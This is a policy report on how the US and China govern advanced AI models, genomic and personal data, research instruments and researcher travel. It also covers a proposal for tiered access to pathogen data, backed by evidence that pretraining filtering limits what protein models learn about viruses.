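President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order sets up voluntary testing before release and invites developers to work with officials on choosing "trusted partners" for early access. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the scheme was delayed for weeks because people in the administration disagreed over how restrictive and how mandatory it should be.

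OpenAI followed this process, or something like it, before the agencies had finished setting it up. In late June, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked the company to initially limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company did not prefer this arrangement for the long term and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

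OpenAI agreed, and released GPT-5.6 to the short list on 26 June, the same day Lutnick restored Anthropic's partners' access to Mythos 5. The two companies were then in a similar position, since the government knew who was using their strongest models and the public was still waiting for access. However, OpenAI's customers had not lost a service they already relied on, and the request about the launch did not make it a crime for OpenAI's foreign engineers to work on their own model.

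No law obliged OpenAI to accept, but whether it could really have refused is unclear. Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Altman spoke directly to Lutnick about GPT-5.6 that week. When Representative Ami Bera asked in July how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

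That threat is a weaker incentive to cooperate because cooperation did not protect Anthropic. The company had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the launch. Three days later, the government required a licence. Neither the executive order nor the letters to Anthropic specified what protection a successful test would give a developer that volunteered its next model.

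## US limits on foreign access to genomic and other personal data

Since April 2025, US rules separate from export controls have restricted foreign access to data because of the people it describes, rather than what it could help someone build. Genomes, medical records and face scans are useful to spies, and many biomedical and facial-recognition models are trained on them.

The broadest of these rules is the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), usually called the bulk data rule. President Biden ordered it in February 2024 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, and it took effect on 8 April 2025, under President Trump. The department was mainly worried about blackmail and tracking. It cited journalists who got 3.6 billion location records from a data broker and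 used them to trace the movements of tens of thousands of military and national security officials. It also argued that AI makes huge datasets more dangerous because it can pick individuals out of them.

### Who and what the bulk data rule covers

The rule binds "US persons", a term that includes American organisations, citizens anywhere and everyone physically in the United States. It limits the data they may give to "countries of concern" and "covered persons". The six countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Covered persons are people who live in those countries, organisations based there or at least half owned from there, and the foreign employees of such organisations, wherever they work.

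This rule depends more on where a person lives than on their nationality. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston counts as a US person, so a colleague can show the student any number of genomes without breaking the rule. Showing the same student controlled technology could require a licence under the deemed export rule.

Six kinds of personal data are covered, once a US person's dealings with the same foreign party over 12 months involve enough of it:

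| Data about Americans | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Genomes, or parts of them | 100 people |
| Other "'omic" data, such as large-scale measurements of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

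A dataset that mixes several kinds of data is subject to the lowest of their thresholds. Anonymised and encrypted records count towards the threshold too. There is no minimum for location data from certain sensitive government sites, or for personal data that a seller markets as belonging to government staff.

The rule does not cover data unrelated to individuals, however useful it is for AI, so a company can sell a Chinese laboratory a set of worked programming problems without breaching it. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argued that Chinese laboratories are buying training data built by American firms, and that policymakers could use existing law to stop the sales.

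### Prohibited and restricted transactions

The rule covers four kinds of deal that give a covered person access to the data. It prohibits data brokerage, meaning the sale, licensing or similar commercial transfer of data. Vendor, employment and investment agreements are "restricted", which means they can go ahead if the American side meets the government's security requirements. The American side must also run a compliance programme, hire an independent auditor every year and keep records for ten years.

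The security requirements are meant to stop the covered person from seeing data in a usable form. In one of the department's examples, a company has built a database of face scans to train facial-recognition software and wants to hire a project manager who lives in a country of concern. A manager may be able to work without seeing the scans, but a contractor hired to label them probably could not, so for some AI work a restriction will amount to a ban.

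All four kinds of deal are prohibited for genomes and other 'omic data above the thresholds, and for blood or tissue from which someone could derive that much data. An American company also can't avoid the rule by selling through a third country. If it sells the data to a European business, for example, the contract must forbid resale to countries of concern, and the company must report any breach within 14 days of learning of it.

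When the department issued the rule, the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The dollar amount rises with inflation. A person who wilfully breaks the rule faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The department can license a deal that the rule would otherwise prohibit, and it aims to answer questions about a specific planned deal within 30 days.

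### What is exempt

Universities and other commenters wanted an exemption for research without federal funding. The department refused, partly because it thought most such research would not need one. All four kinds of deal covered by the rule involve payment or some other benefit, so the rule does not apply to scientists who simply exchange data. It also leaves out data already in an unrestricted public archive and exempts many clinical trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration.

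Work under a federal grant or contract is exempt too. The department reasoned that the funding agencies can set their own conditions, and that grantees should not have to satisfy two regulators at once.

The department also had to address the Berman Amendment, a provision of the emergency powers law that stops presidents from using that law to block the import or export of "information or informational materials". The department reads this phrase as protecting expressive works, such as papers and films, and not technical data. One commenter objected that data is speech. The department answered that courts have repeatedly upheld limits on the sale of financial and consumer records. That answer is good for a broker's list of phone locations but less obviously right for a dataset that scientists compile to explain something, though they remain free to publish their findings.

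### Sharing 400 genomes with a partner in Shanghai

Suppose a laboratory in Boston has the genomes of 400 Americans and wants a university group in Shanghai to help train a model that predicts heart disease from DNA. The dataset is well over the threshold of 100 people, and the Shanghai university is a covered person. Whether Boston can send the files then depends on the money:

| Funding | Answer under the bulk data rule |
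|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs and they publish together | Allowed |
| The Shanghai university gives Boston a grant that requires it to share the genomes | Prohibited |
| Boston pays Shanghai for the work with a private foundation's money | Prohibited |
| A federal grant covers the work with Shanghai | Exempt, subject to the agency's own conditions |
| A federal grant bought only Boston's equipment, and a foundation pays Shanghai | Prohibited |

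The first two answers follow examples in the rule. In one, an American researcher spends months exchanging bulk 'omic data with a co-author in a country of concern, and the rule does not apply because neither side provides anything of value as part of the study. In the other, the same kind of transfer counts as data brokerage because a foreign university provides a grant.

This distinction does little to protect the 400 people. In both cases the genomes are equally sensitive, and the Chinese government could presumably obtain them from the Shanghai university. A university that wants American genomes has a reason to offer co-authorship rather than cash. But Boston should be careful about what else it accepts. Free time on Shanghai's computers might count as "valuable consideration", and training a model is the kind of project in which a partner would offer it.

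The Boston researchers could lawfully share the genomes in two other ways. They could put them in an open archive, if the participants had agreed to that, and the Shanghai researchers could then download them like anyone else. Or a Shanghai researcher could come to Boston and analyse the data there, since a visitor counts as a US person while in the country. However, the trip would be illegal evasion if its purpose was to carry the data home.

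### The National Institutes of Health's own rules

Research funded by a federal grant is exempt from the Justice Department's ban but must meet the funding agency's conditions. For human genomes, that agency is often the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and its conditions are in some ways stricter than the ban.

The NIH keeps much of its sensitive data in controlled-access repositories. A researcher applies for a particular dataset, federal staff review the request, and the researcher signs an agreement limiting how the data may be used and who may see it. Since 25 January 2025, applicants for genomic data have also had to attest that their institution's computers meet SP 800-171, the security standard for controlled unclassified information. COGR, an association of research universities, called this much stricter than the NIH's previous guidance.

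NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 2 April, barred institutions in the six countries of concern from using any controlled-access repository from 4 April. The repositories hold data on cancer, Alzheimer's disease, mental illness, addiction and adolescent brain development, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. A spokesperson said that the NIH was also ending ongoing projects by researchers in those countries.

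While the bulk data rule was in draft, two commenters warned that scientists in countries of concern would lose access to large brain-research datasets funded by the NIH. The Department of Justice called such concerns "unsupported" in January 2025, explaining that the rule exempts the government when it provides access to its own databases. Less than three months later, the NIH closed those databases to the same scientists. It cited the rule and the order behind it, although the rule did not require the closure.

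Further restrictions followed in September. NIH (2025) set common standards for how its repositories receive data, approve users and secure their systems, and phased them in by 25 February 2026. A repository that can't comply may move its data to one that does. A companion policy covers NIH-supported blood, tissue and other samples from Americans. From 24 October 2025, it prohibited holders from sharing these samples with parties in countries of concern, with narrow exceptions, according to UCSF's *NIH Policy on Enhancing Security Measures for Human Biospecimens (NOT-OD-25-160)*. The ban applies even to anonymous samples and, unlike the Justice Department's rule, does not depend on payment.

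NIH funding therefore makes the project harder for the Boston laboratory. If the 400 genomes came from an NIH repository, the laboratory cannot share them with its collaborators in Shanghai. It would also have trouble paying those collaborators from the grant because, according to Syracuse University's *NIH Restrictions on Foreign Collaborators*, the NIH no longer issues awards that include subawards to foreign organisations. The agency is working on a way to fund foreign collaborators directly.

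The rules are less clear if Boston sequenced the genomes itself with NIH money and wants to send them to an unpaid co-author. The April notice applies to repositories and the data associated with them, and it does not mention data that never passed through one. A draft policy of December 2025 would largely close this gap by having institutions protect certain kinds of human data throughout all NIH-supported research, whether or not the data goes into a repository (NIH, 2025). It would cover the Justice Department's categories, individual clinical trial records, and images of the face or head, which would include brain scans. It would apply however few people the data covers. Researchers could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or international agreement required or authorised it.

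The comment period closed in March 2026, and no final version is publicly known. The American Medical Informatics Association supported the NIH's effort to harmonise its policies but warned that rules duplicating existing health privacy law could add paperwork without improving security. The proposal could greatly affect AI research on medical images, because researchers running a small hospital study who now post their scans online would have to find a repository that reviews each user. The NIH expects demand for such repositories to grow and asked commenters what extra resources they would need.

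### Sharing the model instead of the data

A research group in Boston might try to avoid the US limits on sharing genomic data by training a model itself and sending a group in Shanghai only the weights. This would work only if nobody could prompt the model into reproducing genomes it has memorised.

The Department of Justice gives the example of a chatbot that an American subsidiary of a company in a country of concern trains on Americans' health data. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. If it knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce the health data, selling access to the parent is prohibited data brokerage. The department accepts that licensing a chatbot does not necessarily give access to its training data, so a seller with good evidence that its model does not reveal that data should be able to proceed with the sale. The example does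 not specify how much testing a seller must do before it can claim that it had no reason to know the model could reproduce the data.

The NIH notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (28 March 2025) classed generative models trained on controlled-access genomic data, and their weights, as "Data Derivatives". Approved researchers may train such models if the NIH has agreed to that use, but may share them only with collaborators whom the NIH has also approved. They must give up the models when the project closes, though they can apply to renew it. Pasting controlled data into a public chatbot also breaks their agreement with the NIH.

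These limits apply to American researchers as well as foreign ones, because they are meant to protect the people who gave their DNA. Institutions in countries of concern cannot become approved users, so the limits bar them completely. The limits also hinder science considerably, because other groups cannot download a published model to check its results without first getting approval, and a laboratory that lets its project lapse loses the model even if it has leaked nothing.

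The NIH meant this as a stopgap. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (May 2025) described the sharing of these models as temporarily paused and asked for ways to prevent leaks. The measure has lasted more than 18 months, and no replacement is publicly known.

The NIH already allows imputation servers, which could be the basis for a compromise. An imputation server fills in the gaps in a partial genome by comparing it with a reference panel built from other people's genomes. On one such server, built with controlled-access data, users upload their own files and get back encrypted results but never the panel, and the server deletes the data after seven days. NIH (2025) proposed letting more approved researchers run these servers, as long as a federal agency funds or operates them and they have defences against attempts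 to extract the underlying data. A generative model could run on the same terms, though it would need strong defences because users can query it in many more ways.

Limits of this kind are in tension with NSDD-189, which says that agencies may not restrict the reporting of unclassified fundamental research. A model that a university trains and wants to publish is a product of such research. The NIH can reply that the researcher accepted the terms in exchange for the data, and that it promised the participants confidentiality. It can also defend its national security measures by citing a December 2022 spending act, which required it to consider national security in its genomic data policies. The reply is convincing for a model that reproduces someone's genome, but much less so for one that reveals nothing about any participant.

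### Evidence of delay and lost collaboration

Obtaining genomic data was slow long before national security became a reason to restrict it. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) describes the experience of a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that compares children's tumours with data from earlier patients. Data that published papers described as available could take months to obtain, because approvals were slow and files were missing or poorly labelled. These delays occurred even though the researchers were American and the data's owners had agreed to share it. Any study of the 2025 rules would need to separate their effects from such delays.

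The clearest loss since then is the closing of the repositories, which stopped existing projects and covered a database of cancer statistics popular with scientists in China. Public reports do not show how many projects ended, how many papers went unwritten, or how far the bar reduced China's access to American genomes. Chinese scientists can still use open archives, and the bar does not stop Chinese hackers from stealing data.

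The NIH estimates that applicants and others spend 9,784 hours a year on the forms and systems for sharing genomic data, according to PolicyRisk's *NIH Refines Genomic Data Sharing Online Tools*. That is the working time of about five full-time employees, which is small for the whole country. The estimate does not include the cost of making a university's computers meet the security standard, which is likely to be much larger.

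The Department of Justice doubted that its rule would hurt the competitiveness of American genetics "significantly, if at all". The department may well be right about the rule by itself, since the rule does not restrict unpaid collaboration. But the department did not account for a later NIH bar that went further.

### Controls on the instruments that produce the data

In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to limit data at an earlier stage by controlling the instruments that produce it. In the same week that it published the AI Diffusion Rule, it added certain advanced flow cytometers and mass spectrometers, along with related technology, to the Commerce Control List. Exporters need a licence to send these instruments to China. A flow cytometer sends cells past a laser one at a time and measures many features of each. A mass spectrometer identifies molecules, including proteins, by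 their mass.

Hospitals and drug companies use machines like these every day. Commerce was concerned that a rival could use the large amounts of high-quality biological data produced by the advanced versions to train AI models that design biological molecules. It thought such models might contribute to biological weapons or to military projects such as enhancing soldiers' performance.

Controls on machines have one practical advantage over controls on datasets, which is that nobody can copy a mass spectrometer and post it online. But the control does not affect instruments already in Chinese laboratories, which can keep producing data for years. It also does not restrict the measurements, so an American laboratory can measure mouse cells on a controlled machine and publish every result, and a Chinese group can train a model on those results. If the cells came from more than 1,000 Americans,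 the bulk data rule could prohibit selling the protein data to that group, but not giving it away.

The American licence requirement for advanced flow cytometers also has trouble meeting the Corson panel's sole-source test. Sony, a Japanese company, sells them, and Cytek, an American one, has a factory in the Chinese city of Wuxi. Unless other suppliers' governments adopt similar controls, the requirement may mostly change which company makes the sale.

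## China's controls on outgoing technology, data and genetic material

China also restricts outgoing research data, and has controlled the export of its people's genetic material since 1998. It now has three regimes: one for listed technologies, one for "important data" and large collections of personal data, and one for human samples and genomes. A single project may need permission under more than one.

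| | Listed technologies | Important and personal data | Human genetic resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Transferring a restricted technology abroad through trade, investment or cooperation | Sending important data abroad, or personal data above a threshold | Giving foreign organisations access to Chinese samples or genomes |
| Who decides | Ministry of Commerce, with the Ministry of Science and Technology | Cyberspace Administration of China | National Health Commission |
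| Official time limit | 30 working days for leave to negotiate, then 15 to approve the contract | 45 working days, longer for complex cases | 20 working days, with a possible 10 more |
| Penalties | Fine of up to five times the illegal gains, or prosecution | For important data, a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and loss of the business licence | Fine of up to 5 million yuan, or ten times large illegal gains; up to seven years in prison for smuggling samples |

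The 45 days for a data review start only after provincial and national officials have accepted the application, which can take another 12 working days.

### The technology catalogue

The two ministries keep a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to China Daily, a state newspaper, the catalogue was first issued in 2001 and revised in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025. The newspaper quotes a government spokesperson who said the latest revision was meant to maintain "national economic security and development interests" while promoting cooperation with other countries. Companies can export unlisted technologies freely but must file the contract with the commerce ministry, according to Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide*.

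China added AI technologies to its catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export on 28 August 2020. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. One of the new entries covered personalised recommendation based on data analysis, which TikTok uses to choose videos for each user. Anyone buying TikTok's American business would now need Beijing's permission to acquire the algorithm with it. Steptoe's *China Updates Its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export* lists five AI technologies among the additions, including speech synthesis and voice recognition.

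The ministries cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134 in December 2023, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023), but they kept the AI entries. The current version, translated by CSET as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, restricts speech technology for Chinese and minority languages, exam-marking software, and the recognition of handwritten characters. It also covers some training data, namely handwriting samples and the Chinese text collections used for character recognition. None of the software entries mentions large language models or model weights.

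### The review of important data

The Data Security Law of 2021 tells ministries and regions to list the important data in their fields. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, defines this as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. Some of the lists cover data used to develop AI. Rules for the car industry, for example, treat video filmed outside a vehicle as important data if it shows faces or number plates, and developers of self-driving software train their models on this kind of video.

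In March 2024 the regulator relaxed the rules. *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (Hao, 2024), an English text of the new rules, lists protecting data security and promoting the "orderly and free flow of data" among their purposes. Data from academic cooperation can now leave China without a security review, a standard contract or a certificate, as long as it contains no personal information or important data. A physics group in Beijing can therefore send its simulation results to a partner in Geneva without any of these, but a hospital can't send patients' brain scans this way unless it has truly anonymised them.

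For personal information, the requirement depends on how many people's data an organisation has sent abroad since 1 January:

| Type of information | People | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensitive | Under 100,000 | None of the three procedures |
| Not sensitive | 100,000 to 1 million | Standard contract or certificate |
| Not sensitive | 1 million or more | Security review |
| Sensitive, such as health records and face scans | Under 10,000 | Standard contract or certificate |
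| Sensitive | 10,000 or more | Security review |

Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules. Since 2024, other organisations have not had to apply for a review of data as "important" unless the authorities have notified them, or announced publicly, that it is. But the same article requires organisations to identify and declare their important data, so a cautious university still has to check its files. An approval now lasts three years instead of two.

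### Less access to Chinese academic databases

The 2024 exemption helps Chinese researchers send data abroad, but foreign researchers had lost access to some Chinese work a year earlier. In March 2023 CNKI, the largest Chinese academic database, told overseas libraries that it would suspend their access to dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data from 1 April, citing the rules on data exports. Journal articles remained available.

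The regulator had opened a cybersecurity review of CNKI in June 2022, saying the database held important data and sensitive information about major projects and key technologies. It ended the review in September 2023 by fining CNKI 50 million yuan for mishandling users' personal information, not for sending anything abroad. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2023 that studies by American research centres, including CSET, had helped prompt a wider tightening of access to Chinese data. The studies used public Chinese sources to track the country's military and technology.

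Anyone at a subscribing Chinese university can read a dissertation in CNKI. American export rules generally exempt published information, but the Chinese restriction cut off foreigners' access to research that had already been published. It probably did little to stop foreign intelligence services, which could find someone in China with a login, but an ordinary scholar of Chinese AI would find it harder to get around.

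### The DeepSeek and Moonshot investigation

In September 2026 the regulator began investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known AI companies, had let data leak to the American company Anthropic. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relies on unnamed sources, traced the investigation to a 154-page report that Anthropic published on 10 September.

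Anthropic alleged that seven Chinese companies had passed their own customers' questions to its Claude models and collected the answers, and that Moonshot had then used such answers for distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges, including more than 151 million by Alibaba, about 23 million by Moonshot and more than 12.1 million by DeepSeek. In one ten-day period Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and according to Anthropic it did not tell its users it was doing so.

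Beijing was worried about the questions sent to Claude, whereas Washington complained about the answers, which transferred some of Claude's abilities to China. Some of the questions contained information about military facilities, according to ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026), an Israeli news report. Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of Western coverage, adds that Chinese officials visited the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and feared that military, police and corporate data had reached the United States.

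The regulator summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Alibaba had sent far more questions, so officials seem to have cared more about content than number. As Stan notes, neither company had commented publicly by 22 September, and the regulator had not decided on a penalty. No outcome is publicly known. The case shows that a rule on data exports could cover even the questions people type into a chatbot. A Chinese user may not know that a Chinese chatbot is sending a question abroad, and the company that forwards it may be breaking the law.

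### Human genetic resources

The rules on human genetic resources cover samples such as blood and tissue, and the gene and genome data obtained from them. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the main regulation in 2019 with the stated aims of protecting public health, national security and the public interest. The National Health Commission took over enforcement from the science ministry in May 2024. Detailed rules from 2023 exclude clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data, so a hospital's scans are not covered, though the data rules still apply to them.

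Foreign organisations, and Chinese ones under their control, may not collect or store Chinese genetic resources or send them abroad. They must apply for approval jointly with a Chinese partner. The partner must take a real part in the work throughout and have full access to the records and data, and the two sides share any patents.

A Chinese institution that gives genome data to a foreign organisation outside an approved project must report the transfer to the government beforehand and provide a backup copy of the data. The transfer also needs a security review if the data includes exomes (the protein-coding part of the genome) or whole genomes from more than 500 people, or comes from important family lines or certain regions. The threshold in the US bulk data rule is 100 people.

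Suppose the earlier example is reversed, and the Shanghai group has the genomes of 400 Chinese patients and wants the Boston laboratory to help train a model that predicts heart disease. The same rules apply whether or not anyone pays. The two groups need approval for the joint project, and their agreement should let both sides use the data so that Shanghai does not have to file a separate report. The project has too few patients to need a security review because of its size, though it could need one for other reasons. Genomes are sensitive personal information, so the 2024 academic exemption does not cover them, and Shanghai also needs the patients' consent and a standard contract or certificate. Neither the 2019 regulation nor the 2023 rules mention models trained on genomes, so it is unclear whether Boston could publish the weights.

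The best-documented enforcement case is older than these rules. In 2015 the science ministry punished a subsidiary of BGI, the Chinese gene-sequencing company, and Huashan Hospital in Shanghai for working with the University of Oxford without permission on a large study of depression in Chinese women. The BGI subsidiary had also sent some of the genetic information abroad over the internet. The ministry ordered both institutions to stop the study, destroy the research data and samples still in China, and suspend all international work on genetic resources until they passed an inspection. The order could not recover what had already gone to Britain. The ministry did not publish the decisions until October 2018.

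### Travel by AI researchers

Researchers who travel abroad take their knowledge with them, and since 2025 Chinese officials have paid more attention to their travel. *The Wall Street Journal* reported early that year that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Those who went abroad had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met.

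By 2026 some top AI staff at private Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to travel abroad, according to 黃 (2026), *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of a Bloomberg report of 28 September. China had more often applied such limits to executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for a short trip. This was not a general ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted person's family. The accounts come from unnamed people, who said the aim was to keep technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States.

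The published law is narrower. New exit and entry rules, whose official text is in Xinhua's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), took effect on 15 September. The commerce ministry and other departments may stop a citizen from leaving China if that person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that could endanger industrial or technological security. The rules set no maximum length for this ban, although they cap two other kinds at three years. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing and say how to challenge it, but they need not tell the person if doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. The rules' stated purpose includes safeguarding China's "sovereignty, security, and development interests", as translated in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

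*愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), another Taiwanese report, treats these rules as the legal basis for the wider travel checks. That seems doubtful, because the rules require a violation and nobody has accused the engineers' children of exporting technology. A 2012 exit law is a likelier basis, since it lets government departments stop anyone who may endanger national security or interests. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China applies the new rules only once there were cases.

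Beijing's worries grew after Meta bought Manus, an AI company founded in China, for $2 billion. The government eventually made Meta undo the deal, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The same article cites Bloomberg's warning that ambitious specialists may now have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. If many of them leave before they are important enough to need permission to go, China will lose some of the people the policy was meant to keep.

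### What China leaves open

These controls have not stopped Chinese companies from giving their models away. DeepSeek released R1's weights and then described how it trained the model in a *Nature* paper in September 2025. No publicly known Chinese rule requires a licence for releasing weights. This may be partly because the law defines a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a free download does not easily fit that definition.

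A determined official could probably find a way round that. The catalogue, as CSET translates it, restricts technology for translating Chinese into foreign languages if it scores above 4.5 out of 5, probably on a Chinese industry standard from 2019. It also restricts "vulnerability discovery and mining technology". The leading Chinese models translate very well, and Kimi K3 exploited some browser flaws in the British and American tests. There is no public sign that the commerce ministry has applied either entry to an open model, which seems to be its choice rather than the result of a gap in the law.

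The government presents openness as a principle. On 9 September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected the American accusations about distillation and attributed China's progress in AI partly to its commitment to sharing and open cooperation, Sputnik reported. Open weights also have practical advantages. They attract foreign users, and they reveal less than their developers could, because a downloaded model does not show which experiments failed or how the team chose its training data. The Corson panel worried about this kind of know-how, though DeepSeek's detailed papers give some of it away.

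China might add model weights to the catalogue if Chinese models overtook American ones. As long as the best American models are ahead, withholding Chinese weights would deny the United States very little. In July 2025, for example, the ministries added several battery technologies, which CSET reads as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in them. Listing model weights would only restrict new models, since China could not recall weights that were already public.

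## Proposed access levels for pathogen data used to train AI

American and Chinese rules on genomes depend mainly on whose genomes they are and who would receive them. A proposal from February 2026 would restrict data about viruses because of what an AI model could learn from it, and would apply to domestic researchers as well as foreign ones. The concern is that a model trained on this data could help someone design a virus that could cause a pandemic.

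The idea gained support in February 2025 at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed the principle of controlling data to keep AI from helping anyone make biological weapons, but they did not endorse a particular scheme. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) then proposed a scheme in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Several of them also argued for data controls the same month in the *Science* article *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026).

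Biological AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and their developers usually release the weights. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot tell what a user intends or refuse a dangerous request, as a chatbot can, so most of their safeguards have to come from outside the model. Such safeguards are easy to remove once the weights are public, but it is harder to add knowledge that was left out of the model's training.

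Some developers already leave viral data out of training for this reason. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that these developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky and must "make their best guess" (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

### The five levels

Each BDL corresponds to a set of abilities that a model might gain from the data:

| Level | What a model could learn | Main kinds of data | Condition for access |
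|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing on the list of concerns | All other biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Genome and protein sequences, protein structures | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment and escape detection | Sequences labelled with their effects, measurements of which hosts a virus can infect | Accreditation of the user's identity |
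| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity and resist treatment | The same kinds of data for human viruses, results of animal experiments, transmission rates | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Measurements of variants with enhanced properties | Pre-screening |

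The main step is from BDL-1, which covers data on what a virus is made of, to the higher levels, which mostly cover functional data, meaning data on what a virus or a mutation does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data is more dangerous because cells and bodies are too complicated for a model to predict a virus's behaviour from its genes alone.

Each higher level adds security measures as well as access conditions. At BDL-1, a data provider would log each user's activity and stated purpose, and limit how much each user could download. BDL-2 would add physical security keys and hidden watermarks that help officials trace a leaked file. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work with the data inside a secure computing system. The proposal does not define the access conditions, so "pre-screening" could range from a check of a researcher's employer to a full background investigation.

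The names resemble the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two systems are unrelated. A BDL-4 dataset does not have to come from a laboratory with the highest level of containment.

Every restricted level concerns viruses, so data on anthrax, a bacterium, would fall into BDL-0 however useful it was to a terrorist. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent pandemics, because anthrax rarely spreads between people, but it leaves other biological weapons to other rules. BDL-1 is still very broad. Tomatoes are eukaryotes, so on a plain reading a plant scientist who sequenced a new tomato virus would have to put the sequence behind a login. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary and want the final definitions to be clear and narrow.

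They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because doctors and vaccine makers need data immediately in an outbreak. This exception would help most after officials had recognised the outbreak. In the first weeks of a new disease, when scientists in several countries may be comparing unfamiliar sequences, someone would have to decide quickly that the exception applied.

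### What models lose without viral data

The scheme depends on the claim that a model trained without certain data will be bad at the corresponding tasks. Early evidence came from ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which works with genomes. ESM3's developers excluded viral proteins from the training data of its open version, which then did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The Evo 2 team excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model was poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function.

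Some of the researchers who made the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses. Its predictions about these viruses improved, including in one area of security concern. But no version of Evo 2 had been trained on the viral genomes from the start, so the experiment could not show how much of the model's original weakness came from leaving them out.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, provided that comparison for another family of models. The team, mostly from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. They trained some on all the available proteins and others with viral proteins removed. One test asked each model to rank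 mutations by their effect on a protein, and compared its ranking with laboratory measurements. A perfect match would score 1, and a ranking unrelated to the measurements would score 0. The table gives the improvement from the smallest model to the largest:

| Proteins tested | Trained on everything | Trained without viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other | +0.232 | +0.231 |

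Removing viruses from the training data therefore eliminated about two-thirds of the improvement that larger model size would have brought on viral proteins, but almost none of the improvement on other proteins. The largest model scored 0.124 lower on viral proteins than its unfiltered counterpart. Only the two largest models had a statistically significant loss on this test. This trend is encouraging for data controls because larger models are the most likely to be dangerous.

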